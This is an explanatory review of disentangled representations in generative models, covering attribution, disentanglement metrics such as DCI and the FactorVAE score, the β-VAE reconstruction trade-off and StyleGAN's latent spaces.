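# Disentangled latent factors in generative models: attribution, control and the cost to reconstruction quality

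## What it means to divide a generative model by factor

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs or recordings, and then produces new ones of the same kind. In most such models, the internal numbers that determine an object's colour also help determine its shape, position and lighting, so nobody can point to the part that made the object red. Researchers call a model disentangled if each property has its own part, and they have tried to build such models or to find such parts in existing ones.

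In a picture of a red cube in a room with blue walls, the colour of the cube is a *factor*, meaning a property that varies across pictures of this kind. The object's shape and size, the colour of the walls and the height of the camera are also factors. An *encoder* is a network that turns the picture into a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, and a *decoder* is a network that turns the code back into a picture. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) used colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and its models compressed the 12,288 numbers in each image into a code of ten.

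This arrangement does not force each latent number to stand for one factor. A decoder can work just as well from a code whose first two numbers both mix redness with size, in different proportions. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, adopt a common definition: a code is disentangled if a change in one of its numbers corresponds to a change in one factor and leaves the others roughly unchanged. They concede that this is simplistic, because it does not allow for factors that are correlated or form a hierarchy. It can also be too strict. An object's orientation is circular, and Eastwood and Williams found codes that spread it over several numbers resembling its sine and cosine, so it is fairer to ask for one number or group of numbers per factor.

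*Leakage* is a failure in which the part that should hold one factor also carries information about another, or in which altering that part also changes another factor. For example, if increasing the number for redness also makes the cube a little larger, size has leaked into the part for colour.

### Following a score, following a velocity

Diffusion and flow-matching models build a picture from noise step by step. This lets a researcher divide each step's update by factor, as well as the code.

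A diffusion model is trained on real images with random noise of varying strength added. Its network learns the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. The score is an arrow with one component per pixel, pointing in the direction in which the noisy picture's probability rises fastest. For a bell curve with mean m and variance s², the score at x is (m - x)/s², an arrow towards the mean that grows with the distance from it. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly computes the score for the current noise level, moves the picture a little way along it, and lowers the noise level. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as coarse-to-fine, with rough structure appearing before detail.

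A flow-matching model learns a *velocity* instead: the direction and speed in which to move a sample on its way from noise to data. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, use the simplest recipe. They draw random noise z_0, take the latent code z_1 of a real image, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

z_t = (1 - t) z_0 + t z_1

As t goes from 0 to 1, z_t moves in a straight line from the noise z_0 to the image code z_1, with constant velocity z_1 - z_0. The network receives z_t and t, and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and this velocity. To generate an image, the sampler starts with fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a small step along the velocity the network predicts at each step, until t reaches 1. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

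The network's input does not include the two endpoints, so the velocity it learns is an average over all the images that a given piece of noise might still become. Suppose a code is a single number and real images have only the codes 3 and -3, equally often. Noise at -1 on its way to 3 passes through 0 at t = 0.25, with velocity 4. Noise at 1 on its way to -3 passes through 0 at the same moment, with velocity -4. Squared error is smallest at the average, so the network learns a velocity of 0 there. This averaging makes the actual paths bend, even though every training path was straight. For this reason, according to *GenSBI* (2026), a software package for fitting scientific simulators, 10 to 50 steps are typical, where a straight path would need one.

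When the noise is Gaussian, the score and velocity can each be computed from the other (*Generative Models*, 2026). For the linear path above, with score s, the velocity is (z_t + (1 - t) s) / t. Dividing the score into per-factor shares therefore also divides the velocity, except for the term z_t / t, which belongs to no factor.

### Two kinds of attribution, and control

The claim under test is that if the code or the update divides into parts that each correspond to one factor, a person can *attribute* the output and *control* it. Attributing means saying which factor produced what, and controlling means changing one factor while the others stay the same. The parts may be single latent numbers, terms in a sum of scores or velocities, or *factor tokens*, which are small vectors, computed from an image, that steer the generator and should each hold one factor. Every method relies on some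 assumption to get its parts, because unlabelled data alone do not determine the factors, as Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019.

"Attribution" has two meanings here. *Additive attribution* divides the model's output or update into shares that sum to the whole. *Interventional attribution* credits a factor with the change in output when only that factor changes. Shares are easily mistaken for effects, but even a very small model can show that they differ.

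Suppose the redness of one pixel on the cube is the product of two factors: a lamp, which is off (0) or on (1), and red paint, which is absent (0) or present (1). With the lamp on and the paint present, the redness is 1. Switching off the lamp alone lowers the redness by 1, and so does removing the paint alone. These effects sum to 2, so no shares that sum to 1 can match them, including the natural additive split, which gives each factor half.

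A share of zero can also mislead. Suppose another pixel depends only on camera height, and is dark at the lowest position, bright halfway up and equally dark again at the top. If the camera is at the top and the baseline is the lowest position, height gets a share of zero because the pixel's brightness is the same at both, even though lowering the camera halfway would make the pixel bright.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for methods that meet two conditions. The shares must sum to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline, and when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's share must depend only on that feature's function. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, meet both. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks,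 a user who has only such shares cannot count on doing better than a random guess about whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the feature matters near the example at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that mistakenly took shares near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. They propose instead changing the feature many times and running the model each time to see how the output changes.

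The theorem is about input features, so it does not by itself rule out dividing a velocity by factor, but its main reason still applies. Shares that sum to the whole are easy to produce. Chi and colleagues divide a velocity with attention masks whose weights sum to one at every location, and random weights could meet the same condition. Generating in many steps further widens the gap between a factor's share and the effect of changing that factor, because a change at the first step moves the starting point of every later step, and the network computes new velocities from there. The two kinds of attribution agree in one important case, when the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one factor. A factor's share is then exactly what disappears when someone resets that factor to its baseline.

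Control requires more than interventional attribution. If turning up the number for redness also enlarges the cube, we have correctly learned what that number does, but we still can't change the colour alone. Researchers usually test control by *traversal*, moving one latent number through its range and decoding the results, or by *swapping*, replacing one part of an image's code with the same part of another image's code. Chi and colleagues swap factor tokens and show pictures in which the wall colour or the object's shape transfers from one image to another while the rest stays the same. These demonstrations are persuasive but hard to compare. Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for spotting a failure, but too subjective and too slow to inspect for ranking methods.

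### Rebuilding an image and inventing one

Splitting a model by factor can reduce two kinds of quality. The first, *reconstruction quality*, is how closely the model rebuilds a given input from its code. The simplest measure is squared error, which is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, averaged over all pixels. This measure has a known bias towards blur. If the code leaves a pixel equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a grey guess of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, while a guess of black or white has an expected error of 0.5.

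LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is an attempt to get closer to human judgement. It runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs, compares the activations at several layers, and adds up the differences with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS penalises a slight shift of an edge less than squared error does, but a difference that the classifier does not respond to adds nothing to the score.

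*Sample quality* is how much the generated outputs, as a group, resemble real data. The usual measure is FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. One passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through a classifier called Inception, and summarises the features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

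|μ_r - μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g - 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better. Small sets give inflated values, so two FIDs are comparable only for equal numbers of images. And FID never compares an image with its own original. A program that ignored the code and returned a random training photograph would score almost perfectly on FID and reconstruct nothing.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. The generator maps codes to images, but not images to codes. Chi and colleagues attribute the limited reconstruction ability of such models to the difficulty of finding a code for a given photograph. For some photographs, there may be no code that reproduces them well.

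The opposite case is an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that learn only to rebuild their input. *NashAE* (Yeats, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains one with a penalty that makes each latent number hard to predict from the rest. It tended to rebuild images better than variational autoencoders, which keep their codes close to a fixed distribution so that one can later draw new codes from it. But NashAE is not a generative model, which Yeats and colleagues list as a limitation. Its training fixes no distribution of codes to draw from, so a code picked at random may decode to nothing recognisable.

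### Measuring separation

Most measures of disentanglement require images whose factors are known, and four datasets recur throughout the field. Cars3D contains about 18,000 rendered images of cars that vary in three factors, including viewpoint. Shapes3D contains 480,000 rendered images of an object in a room, which vary in floor hue, wall hue, and the object's hue, size, shape and orientation. The "toy" version of MPI3D contains about 1.04 million rendered images with seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour, and a horizontal and a vertical axis. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each photograph with 40 yes-or-no labels such as *bangs* or *eyeglasses*.

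Rendered sets let a researcher hold one factor fixed and vary everything else, and the *FactorVAE score* of Kim and Mnih relies on this. The researcher draws a batch of images that share one value of a factor, such as the same wall colour, and differ at random in all other respects. The researcher then encodes the images, divides each latent number by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and notes which number varies least within the batch. After many batches, a majority vote links each latent number to the factor that was most often fixed when that number varied least. Kim and Mnih refer to the error rate of this vote, but later work such as *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports its accuracy on new batches, so a higher score is better.

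The FactorVAE score fixed a serious flaw in an older measure, which trained a linear classifier on averaged differences between codes. Kim and Mnih show that a model that did not encode orientation could still reach 100 per cent on the older measure. But moderate leakage can leave the FactorVAE score unchanged, because it depends only on which number varies least. Suppose a code has two numbers, "colour plus 0.3 times size" and "size plus 0.3 times colour", where colour and size are independent and vary equally. With colour fixed, the first number keeps about 8 per cent of its variance and the second about 92 per cent. The vote is therefore correct, and with large batches the score is 1, even though each number carries both factors.

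*DCI*, the framework of Eastwood and Williams, trains a predictor for each factor. Each predictor takes the whole code as input, and R_ij denotes how important latent i is for predicting factor j. The framework uses these predictors to define three quantities.

- *Disentanglement* asks whether a latent number serves one factor only. Turn its importances into proportions, P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik, and compute D_i = 1 - H(P_i), where H is the entropy, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. D_i is 1 if the latent helps to predict a single factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall figure, often written DCI-D, weights each latent by its total importance.
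- *Completeness* is the same calculation for each factor across the latents, with the number of latents as the base. It is 1 if a single latent number holds the whole factor.
- *Informativeness* is how well the predictors do, measured by their error: can one recover the factors from the code at all?

For the leaky two-number code above, a linear predictor gives importances in a ratio of 1 to 0.3. The resulting DCI-D is about 0.22, a poor score, even though the same code scores perfectly on another measure.

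Many papers report DCI-D alone, which is risky. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) proved that factors missing from the code drop out of the weighted averages. A code that captures one factor of ten cleanly and loses the other nine therefore scores perfectly on disentanglement and completeness, and only the informativeness score shows the loss. Extra latents also distort DCI-D. In their synthetic tests, the score of a code that mixed its factors rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten. If one factor is a function of another, even a perfect code can score below the maximum.

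The score also depends on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams scored the same variational autoencoder at 0.67 with a sparse linear predictor and at 0.86 with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. Researchers now tend to use boosted trees, which *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) fits on 10,000 training images. Eastwood and new co-authors extended the framework in *DCI-ES* (2022), adding measures of how easily a predictor can extract the factors and how large the code is. Factor tokens further complicate scoring because they are vectors. Chi and colleagues compress high-dimensional representations with principal component analysis before scoring them, so the scores describe the compressed version.

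CelebA has attribute labels but no underlying factors that can be varied directly, so Yeats and colleagues devised *TAD*, the total AUROC difference. AUROC is the probability that a latent variable ranks a random image with an attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TAD is the sum, over attributes, of the difference in AUROC between the best latent and the runner-up. An attribute counts only if its best AUROC reaches 0.75 and no other attribute predicts it too well. The second condition removed *male*, *wearing lipstick* and other attributes between which one would expect leakage.

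TAD is a sum, so it is not capped at 1. The best NashAE setting scored 0.543 with five attributes captured, an average gap of about 0.11 per attribute out of a possible 0.5. TAD falls if two latents hold the same attribute, but not if one latent holds two attributes, since that latent can produce the gap for both.

The measures can rank models differently. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared models on Shapes3D. DIP-VAE-II scored highest on DCI (0.867) and on the FactorVAE score (0.996), while β-VAE scored highest on two measures that, like TAD, use the gap between the best and second-best latents.

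A more basic limit is that the FactorVAE score, DCI and TAD are computed from the encoder's output, without running the generator. They measure whether a factor can be read from the code, which is a weaker property than being able to change the image through it. Yeats and colleagues observed this difference on CelebA. In an autoencoder trained without their penalty, they took the latent that best detected an attribute such as *blond* and varied it across its range. Sometimes the image did not change meaningfully, and sometimes odd artefacts appeared. They suspect that other latents held the same information, so changing one alone either had no effect or gave the decoder a combination unlike any in its training.

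## β-VAE and FactorVAE: where the cost to reconstruction was measured

Researchers first measured how much reconstruction quality is lost by separating latent factors in variational autoencoders (VAEs), where a single setting, β, seemed to control the trade-off. Higgins and colleagues introduced β in 2017. Raising it tended to make each latent variable represent one factor, but it also made the reconstructed images worse.

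The encoder of a VAE does not output one fixed code. For each image x it outputs a mean and a variance for every latent number, and during training the code z is a random draw from the resulting bell curves. Call this distribution q(z|x). The probability that the decoder gives to the original image, given z, is p(x|z). Training also compares q(z|x) with a fixed distribution p(z), the *prior*, which usually consists of independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A β-VAE maximises the average over all images of

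E[log p(x|z)] - β KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE objective. The argument for a larger β is that the latent numbers are independent under the prior, so if the real factors also vary independently, pushing the codes towards the prior might give each factor its own number.

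### How β limits information

The penalty has two parts, and only one of them concerns independence. Pick a random image, encode it, and call the distribution of the resulting code q(z), the pooled code. For any image, log(q(z|x)/p(z)) equals log(q(z|x)/q(z)) plus log(q(z)/p(z)). Averaging over codes and images gives an identity that Kim and Mnih take from earlier work:

average of KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) || p(z))

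I(x;z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much information the code carries about the image. The second term is the distance of the pooled code from the prior. Because β multiplies both terms, raising it puts more pressure on the encoder to reduce each of them. Reducing the distance makes the latent numbers more independent, but reducing I(x;z) removes information the decoder needs to rebuild the image. If β is large enough, the best encoder outputs the prior for every image, so the penalty is zero and the code carries no information about the image.

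A linear example shows how large the loss is. Suppose the data vary along three independent directions with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, each following a bell curve, and that the encoder and decoder are linear. The decoder assumes noise of variance s in each direction. If it rebuilds a direction with expected squared error D, the reconstruction term falls by D/(2s). Rebuilding a direction of variance v to within D takes at least ½ ln(v/D) units of information, and a linear VAE can reach this minimum with a pooled code that matches the prior exactly. For each direction, then, training minimises

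D/(2s) + (β/2) ln(v/D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives D = βs. The error never needs to exceed v, because the decoder can always output the average and use no information at all. The expected error is therefore min(v, βs). With s = 0.1:

| Variance of the direction | Error at β = 1 | Error at β = 4 | Bits in the code at β = 1 | Bits in the code at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.66 | 1.66 |
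| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 1.05 | 4.98 | 2.32 |

Quadrupling β removes exactly one bit from each direction that has at least one. The weakest direction had only 0.66 bits, so it disappears from the code, and total error rises from 0.3 to 1.05.

"Weakest" here means contributing least to pixel variance, which may have little to do with what a person would call important. A reconstruction can lose the shape of a small object but keep the colour of a large wall. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained VAEs on small shapes placed over random patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*, and the reconstructions lost the shape. The formula would predict this if the background accounts for most of the pixel variance.

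The extra error in the linear example also brings no gain in independence, because the pooled code already matches the prior at β = 1. Real networks are not linear and their pooled codes do not match the prior, so a larger β may well bring some independence. But the example suggests looking for a penalty that does not reduce I(x;z).

### Penalising dependence only

FactorVAE, the model that Kim and Mnih proposed, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds such a penalty. It maximises the average of

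E[log p(x|z)] - KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) - γ KL(q(z) || q(z_1) q(z_2) ... q(z_d))

where d is the number of latent numbers. The last divergence is the *total correlation*. It compares the pooled code with what the pooled code would be if each latent number kept its own distribution but had no relation to the others, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. In the linear example it is already zero for the ordinary VAE, so the total error stays at 0.3 whatever the value of γ.

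For a real network, nobody can compute the total correlation directly, because q(z) is a mixture with one component per training image. Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network. They take a batch of codes and shuffle each latent number separately across the batch, which destroys any relation between the numbers. The second network learns to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones, and the average log-odds it gives to the original codes estimates the total correlation. The VAE trains to lower this estimate. In their tests the estimate was consistently too low, but the true value also fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ. β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, has the same objective but uses a different estimator.

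A low total correlation proves little by itself. An encoder that ignores its input and always outputs the prior has a total correlation of zero. Kim and Mnih therefore plotted the FactorVAE score against reconstruction error. They used Shapes3D and also dSprites, a set of 737,280 black-and-white images of a shape that varies in kind, size, orientation and horizontal and vertical position. They trained ten models with different random seeds at each setting. These are their results from 2018:

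| Dataset | Model | Best mean score | Best single run | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | β-VAE | about 0.73 (β = 4) | 0.814 (β = 4) | about 45 (β = 4) |
| dSprites | FactorVAE | about 0.82 (γ = 40) | 0.889 (γ = 35) | about 45 (γ = 40) |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | similar to FactorVAE | 1.00 (β = 32) | 3570 (β = 24) |
| Shapes3D | FactorVAE | similar to β-VAE | 1.00 (γ = 7) | 3515 (γ = 36) |

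On dSprites, FactorVAE separated the factors better than β-VAE at the same error. On Shapes3D it separated them about equally well at a lower error, barely above that of an ordinary VAE. The gap of 55 is hard to judge because the error is a cross-entropy summed over all pixels, and a mid-grey pixel adds at least 0.69 even when it is reconstructed perfectly. The total of 3515 therefore includes a large amount that no model could remove, so it would be wrong to describe the gap as 1.6 per cent of the error.

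Neither method separated every factor. On dSprites, both separated position and size but did poorly on orientation and shape. On Shapes3D, although the best runs scored perfectly, both methods often failed to separate the object's shape from its size.

FactorVAE also did worse than an ordinary VAE in a way that reconstruction error didn't capture. Kim and Mnih took the best-scoring model of each kind and estimated its log-likelihood, the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the data (higher is better). On dSprites it was -43.3 for an ordinary VAE, -46.1 for β-VAE and -51.9 for FactorVAE. On Shapes3D FactorVAE's -3520 was better than β-VAE's -3534 and close to the ordinary VAE's -3517. Kim and Mnih's judgments of the samples reversed the order of FactorVAE and β-VAE on both datasets. They found FactorVAE's samples more representative on dSprites, where β-VAE sometimes drew two shapes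 in one image, and β-VAE's more coherent on Shapes3D. These comparisons are of single models, so they don't settle much, but they show that models with the same reconstruction error can still differ in other ways.

A later comparison was less favourable to the total correlation penalty. In *Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2023) trained β-VAE with β = 6 and β-TCVAE with a penalty weight of 12, ten times each. On dSprites, β-TCVAE had a reconstruction error of 73.0, against 48.8 for β-VAE. Their FactorVAE scores were nearly equal (0.73 and 0.74), but β-TCVAE scored much higher on DCI disentanglement, 0.47 to 0.30. The two penalty strengths are not equivalent, so this does not refute Kim and Mnih, but it does show that penalising dependence can worsen reconstruction at some strengths. Outside the linear case, the most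 informative code may have dependent latent numbers, and removing the dependence then loses information as well.

### Independent codes can still mix the factors

All these penalties aim at independence, but independent latent numbers can each carry several factors. Let a stand for colour and b for size, and suppose they are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and follow bell curves. Now define

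u = (a + b)/√2 and w = (a - b)/√2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a flip. The new numbers u and w are also independent, with the same distribution as a and b, so their total correlation is zero. A decoder can recover a as (u + w)/√2 and b as (u - w)/√2. It can therefore draw the same images with the same probabilities as it would from a and b, even though changing u changes both colour and size.

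In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any prior with a density and at least two independent latent numbers, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the distribution unchanged but make every new number depend on every old one. The prior need not be a bell curve, because one can stretch each latent number into a bell curve, rotate, and stretch back. A method trained only on unlabelled images cannot distinguish the original code from its mixed versions, because they all produce the same images equally often, and a code that is right for one version is wrong for another.

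Under the theorem, a VAE can still succeed on a given dataset, but only if some assumption built into the model happens to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues asked researchers to state those assumptions. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) accept the proof but reply that VAE training favours some of these codes over others. The encoder adds noise, so a sampled code often lands near the codes of other images. A code that places similar images near each other therefore does better than one that scrambles them, even when both could produce the same images.

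Rotations are an exception. Mathieu and colleagues proved that, with the usual prior, rotating the code leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged for every β. The proof applies when the encoder's noise can rotate with the code. Most VAEs require the noise in different latent numbers to be independent, so some rotations can still score better than others. In the linear example, the stronger directions get less noise relative to their size, so a rotated code would need correlated noise, which such an encoder cannot produce. But if two factors contribute equally to the pixels, they get equal noise, and all rotations of the two are equally good.

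### How much the random seed matters

If a clean code and a mixed one score almost equally well on the objective, chance should strongly influence the result. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 models with the same network architecture.

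The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over measures and datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength, and no method was consistently best. Kim and Mnih's lead of 0.82 over 0.73 was an average over ten seeds, so differences between seeds may not fully explain it. But they used the factor labels to find the best γ and β, which is impossible with unlabelled photographs.

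There is also no good way to tell without labels which runs happened to separate the factors well. Reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the estimated total correlation showed no clear pattern that would identify them. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and strength on a labelled dataset and reusing them elsewhere. With the same measure and a different dataset, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one 59.3 per cent of the time. When the measure changed too, the figure was 54.9 per cent, barely better than chance.

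The penalties apply to codes sampled with noise, and the study found that stronger penalties generally made these codes less correlated. But researchers normally use the mean that the encoder outputs, without the noise, and the correlation between the means usually rose with the penalty. The only consistent exception was DIP-VAE-I, a variant that penalises correlation between the means directly. If two latent numbers have identical means with variance 0.1 and independent noise with variance 0.9, for example, the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.1, while the means have a correlation of 1. Changing one of these means alone would give the decoder an unfamiliar combination, the problem that Yeats and colleagues suspected on CelebA.

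### Separation without a larger β

Mathieu and colleagues changed the prior to try to break the rotation symmetry with less loss of reconstruction quality. In one version, they gave the latent variables priors of different widths, either learned or set from the main directions of variation in the data. In another, they replaced the normal distributions with Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails. Under either prior, some rotations of the code fit better than others.

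Mathieu and colleagues found that, on dSprites, priors of unequal width gave a better FactorVAE score at the same reconstruction loss, and learning the width improved the score further. Student-t priors also improved the score with only a small loss in reconstruction quality, although very heavy tails reduced the gain. With the usual prior, raising β did not improve the score, whereas Kim and Mnih had obtained their best β-VAE score at β = 4. Differences between seeds may partly explain this conflict, since they were very large even with 100 networks trained per setting. Mathieu and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence that separating factors need not worsen reconstruction. However, it is limited to a simple dataset, and the axes a prior favours may not be the ones a person would name.

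Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, go further and argue that the penalty was never the main source of separation. In their account, it only makes the codes of different images overlap. When a sampled code lands among the codes of another image, the decoder draws the wrong picture, and the reconstruction error is smallest if the two pictures have similar pixels. Training therefore places images with similar pixels next to each other. In Shapes3D, a slightly larger object covers most of the same pixels as the original, so pixel distance happens to follow the size factor. On this view, the standard datasets make the methods look better at separating factors than they are.

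Michlo and colleagues tested the idea by building a dataset where pixel distance doesn't reflect how far apart the factor values are. In their example, a chess piece always stands in the middle of a square, so its images on different squares never overlap, and squared error is the same whether it moves one square or seven. VAE-based methods failed to separate the factors of the new dataset, but succeeded again after the researchers changed the reconstruction loss. For example, comparing blurred images of the chessboard would make nearby positions overlap and restore their order. No value of β could supply this ordering, so on such data a larger β would only make reconstruction worse. Changing the loss makes reconstruction quality harder to compare, because a model trained on one kind of error is at a disadvantage when judged by another.

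If disentanglement depends on overlap between codes, removing the penalty on I(x;z) is risky. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) does this for simulations of fluid flow. It sets the weight on I(x;z) to zero to preserve reconstruction fidelity and puts a large weight on total correlation. In the linear example, this would let the encoder's noise shrink to zero, along with the reconstruction error. Mathieu and colleagues warn that a code with too little overlap becomes a lookup table, in which nearby codes need not mean similar images. Kim and Mnih had tried the adversarial autoencoder, an older model that also leaves out the penalty on I(x;z), and it scored somewhat below FactorVAE on dSprites. A variant that kept the ordinary penalty also scored below FactorVAE, so the missing term may not be the reason.

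### Changing β during training

A less drastic fix is to use a strong penalty early in training and a weak one later. DynamicVAE starts with a large β and lowers it automatically, so that the factors can separate before the code captures detail. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it beat β-VAE on both disentanglement and reconstruction. On dSprites, its FactorVAE score was 0.82 against 0.74 for β-VAE, and its reconstruction error was 19.3 against 48.8. On Shapes3D, the scores were 0.87 and 0.82, and the errors were 31.0 and 35.0. These gains from changing the schedule are larger than most gains from new penalties.

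Wu and colleagues worry that information about a factor spreads into other latents as the penalty weakens, and late in training they saw DynamicVAE's best latents lose information about their factors. Their own model, DeVAE, decodes images from two versions of the code throughout training, one with β = 1 for detail and one with β = 40 for separation. The second is a rescaled copy of the first, so both share the same axes. DeVAE did not beat DynamicVAE overall. On dSprites it scored 0.80 with an error of 48.3, though the error varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 28).

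More recent work has weakened the assumption that a larger β improves separation. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) trained β-VAEs on four datasets with many learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. On dSprites and Falcor3D, a set of rendered indoor scenes, raising β from 1 to 2 produced the usual trade-off of better separation and worse reconstruction. On MPI3D and Isaac3D, which show a robot arm, lower values of β tended to be better for both, and values below 1 were worth trying. The exact rankings deserve some caution because separation was measured with the older score that Kim and Mnih had criticised. Still, the linear example offers a plausible explanation for the MPI3D result. The objects in MPI3D are small, so their shape and size contribute little to the pixels and are the first factors a large β removes from the code, which leaves them without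 latent numbers of their own.

L-VAE learns the balance between the reconstruction and disentanglement terms with the network's other parameters, and adds a further term to keep either from dominating. It ranked first or second on the disentanglement measures across the four datasets, in comparisons that included β-VAE and DynamicVAE. This avoids a compute-intensive search over β, but the result still depends on how much each factor affects the pixels.

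*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) adds a term that favours high entropy in each latent number, meaning that the number takes a wide range of values. Entropy limits how much a latent can reveal about the factors, so the term counteracts β's tendency to strip information from the weaker latents. On dSprites the FactorVAE score was 0.891, against 0.847 for the comparison model. One configuration cut reconstruction error by 38 per cent, though others did not show the same gain. The term also causes a form of leakage, in which factors with few possible values, such as shape and size in dSprites, tend to share one latent because together they have more entropy than either has alone. Changing the shape through that latent then risks changing the size as well.

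*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) proves that separation limits reconstruction, but in a different sense of reconstruction. Its method splits a signal into components and aims to make their embeddings differ from each other while keeping each close to the embedding of the whole signal. If two components are a distance s apart, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, their distances from the whole must add up to at least s/2. This is much like the triangle inequality, which implies that two points far apart cannot both be close to a third. The bound arises because every part is meant to resemble the whole, and it does not limit how well a decoder could rebuild the signal from all the parts together.

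### Adding the detail afterwards

The remaining repairs start with a poor reconstruction and improve it with a second model. Srivastava, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Reconstruction of Disentangled Representation Learners via Multi-Stage Modeling*, attribute the trade-off to correlated detail. Fine texture in a photograph depends on many properties that vary together, which a short code of independent numbers cannot represent. They first train a model such as β-TCVAE to find the factors. A second generative model, conditioned on those factors, then learns the missing correlated variables and produces the final image. They report much higher reconstruction quality than earlier methods on several standard benchmarks, with equivalent disentanglement.

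This repairs image quality, but the disentanglement scores are almost guaranteed to stay the same, because the scored code comes from the same encoder. In the linear example at β = 4, a second stage could restore the direction of variance 0.25 and reduce the error. That direction would return as part of the added detail, possibly mixed with everything else the first stage had missed. If it represented the object's orientation, the picture would show the right orientation, but there would still be no latent variable for changing it.

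*High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation* (2020) uses a GAN for the second stage. It divides the code into c, the factors that a VAE has already learned, and s, a "nuisance" part for correlated variation. It freezes the VAE's encoder and trains a generator on both parts, with an extra term that keeps c recoverable from the generated image. Without such a term, the generator could produce images from s alone. The GAN makes the samples more realistic, but the frozen encoder provides only c, so reconstructing a particular photograph would also require finding its s. Later methods use a diffusion model as the decoder instead of a GAN.

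## StyleGAN: easy edits against accurate reconstruction

A GAN has no encoder, so it avoids the penalty that β places on information in a VAE's latent code. The most studied case is StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Its design made samples more realistic and easier to edit, but editing a real photograph involves a tradeoff between ease of editing and accurate reconstruction.

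An ordinary GAN feeds random noise z into its first layer. StyleGAN first passes z, a list of 512 normally distributed numbers, through an eight-layer *mapping network*. The output w is also a list of 512 numbers, in a space called W. The image starts as a fixed 4 by 4 array, which 18 layers enlarge to 1024 by 1024 pixels. At each layer, w sets a *style*, which is a scale and an offset for every channel of features. The layer resets each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 before applying the new style, so each style directly controls only one layer. Extra noise at every layer supplies details such as the placement of individual hairs.

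StyleGAN gives some control without any labels. When Karras and colleagues combined the early layers' styles from one face with the later layers' styles from another, the generated face had the pose, face shape and glasses of the first and the colours of the second.

They also argue that W should be less entangled than z. The distribution of z is fixed, and the generator must produce each combination of factors as often as it appears in the training data. If the data contain no long-haired men, no region of z should produce one, so paths that change only hair length have to bend around the missing combination. W has no fixed distribution, so it can leave a gap there and keep the paths straight.

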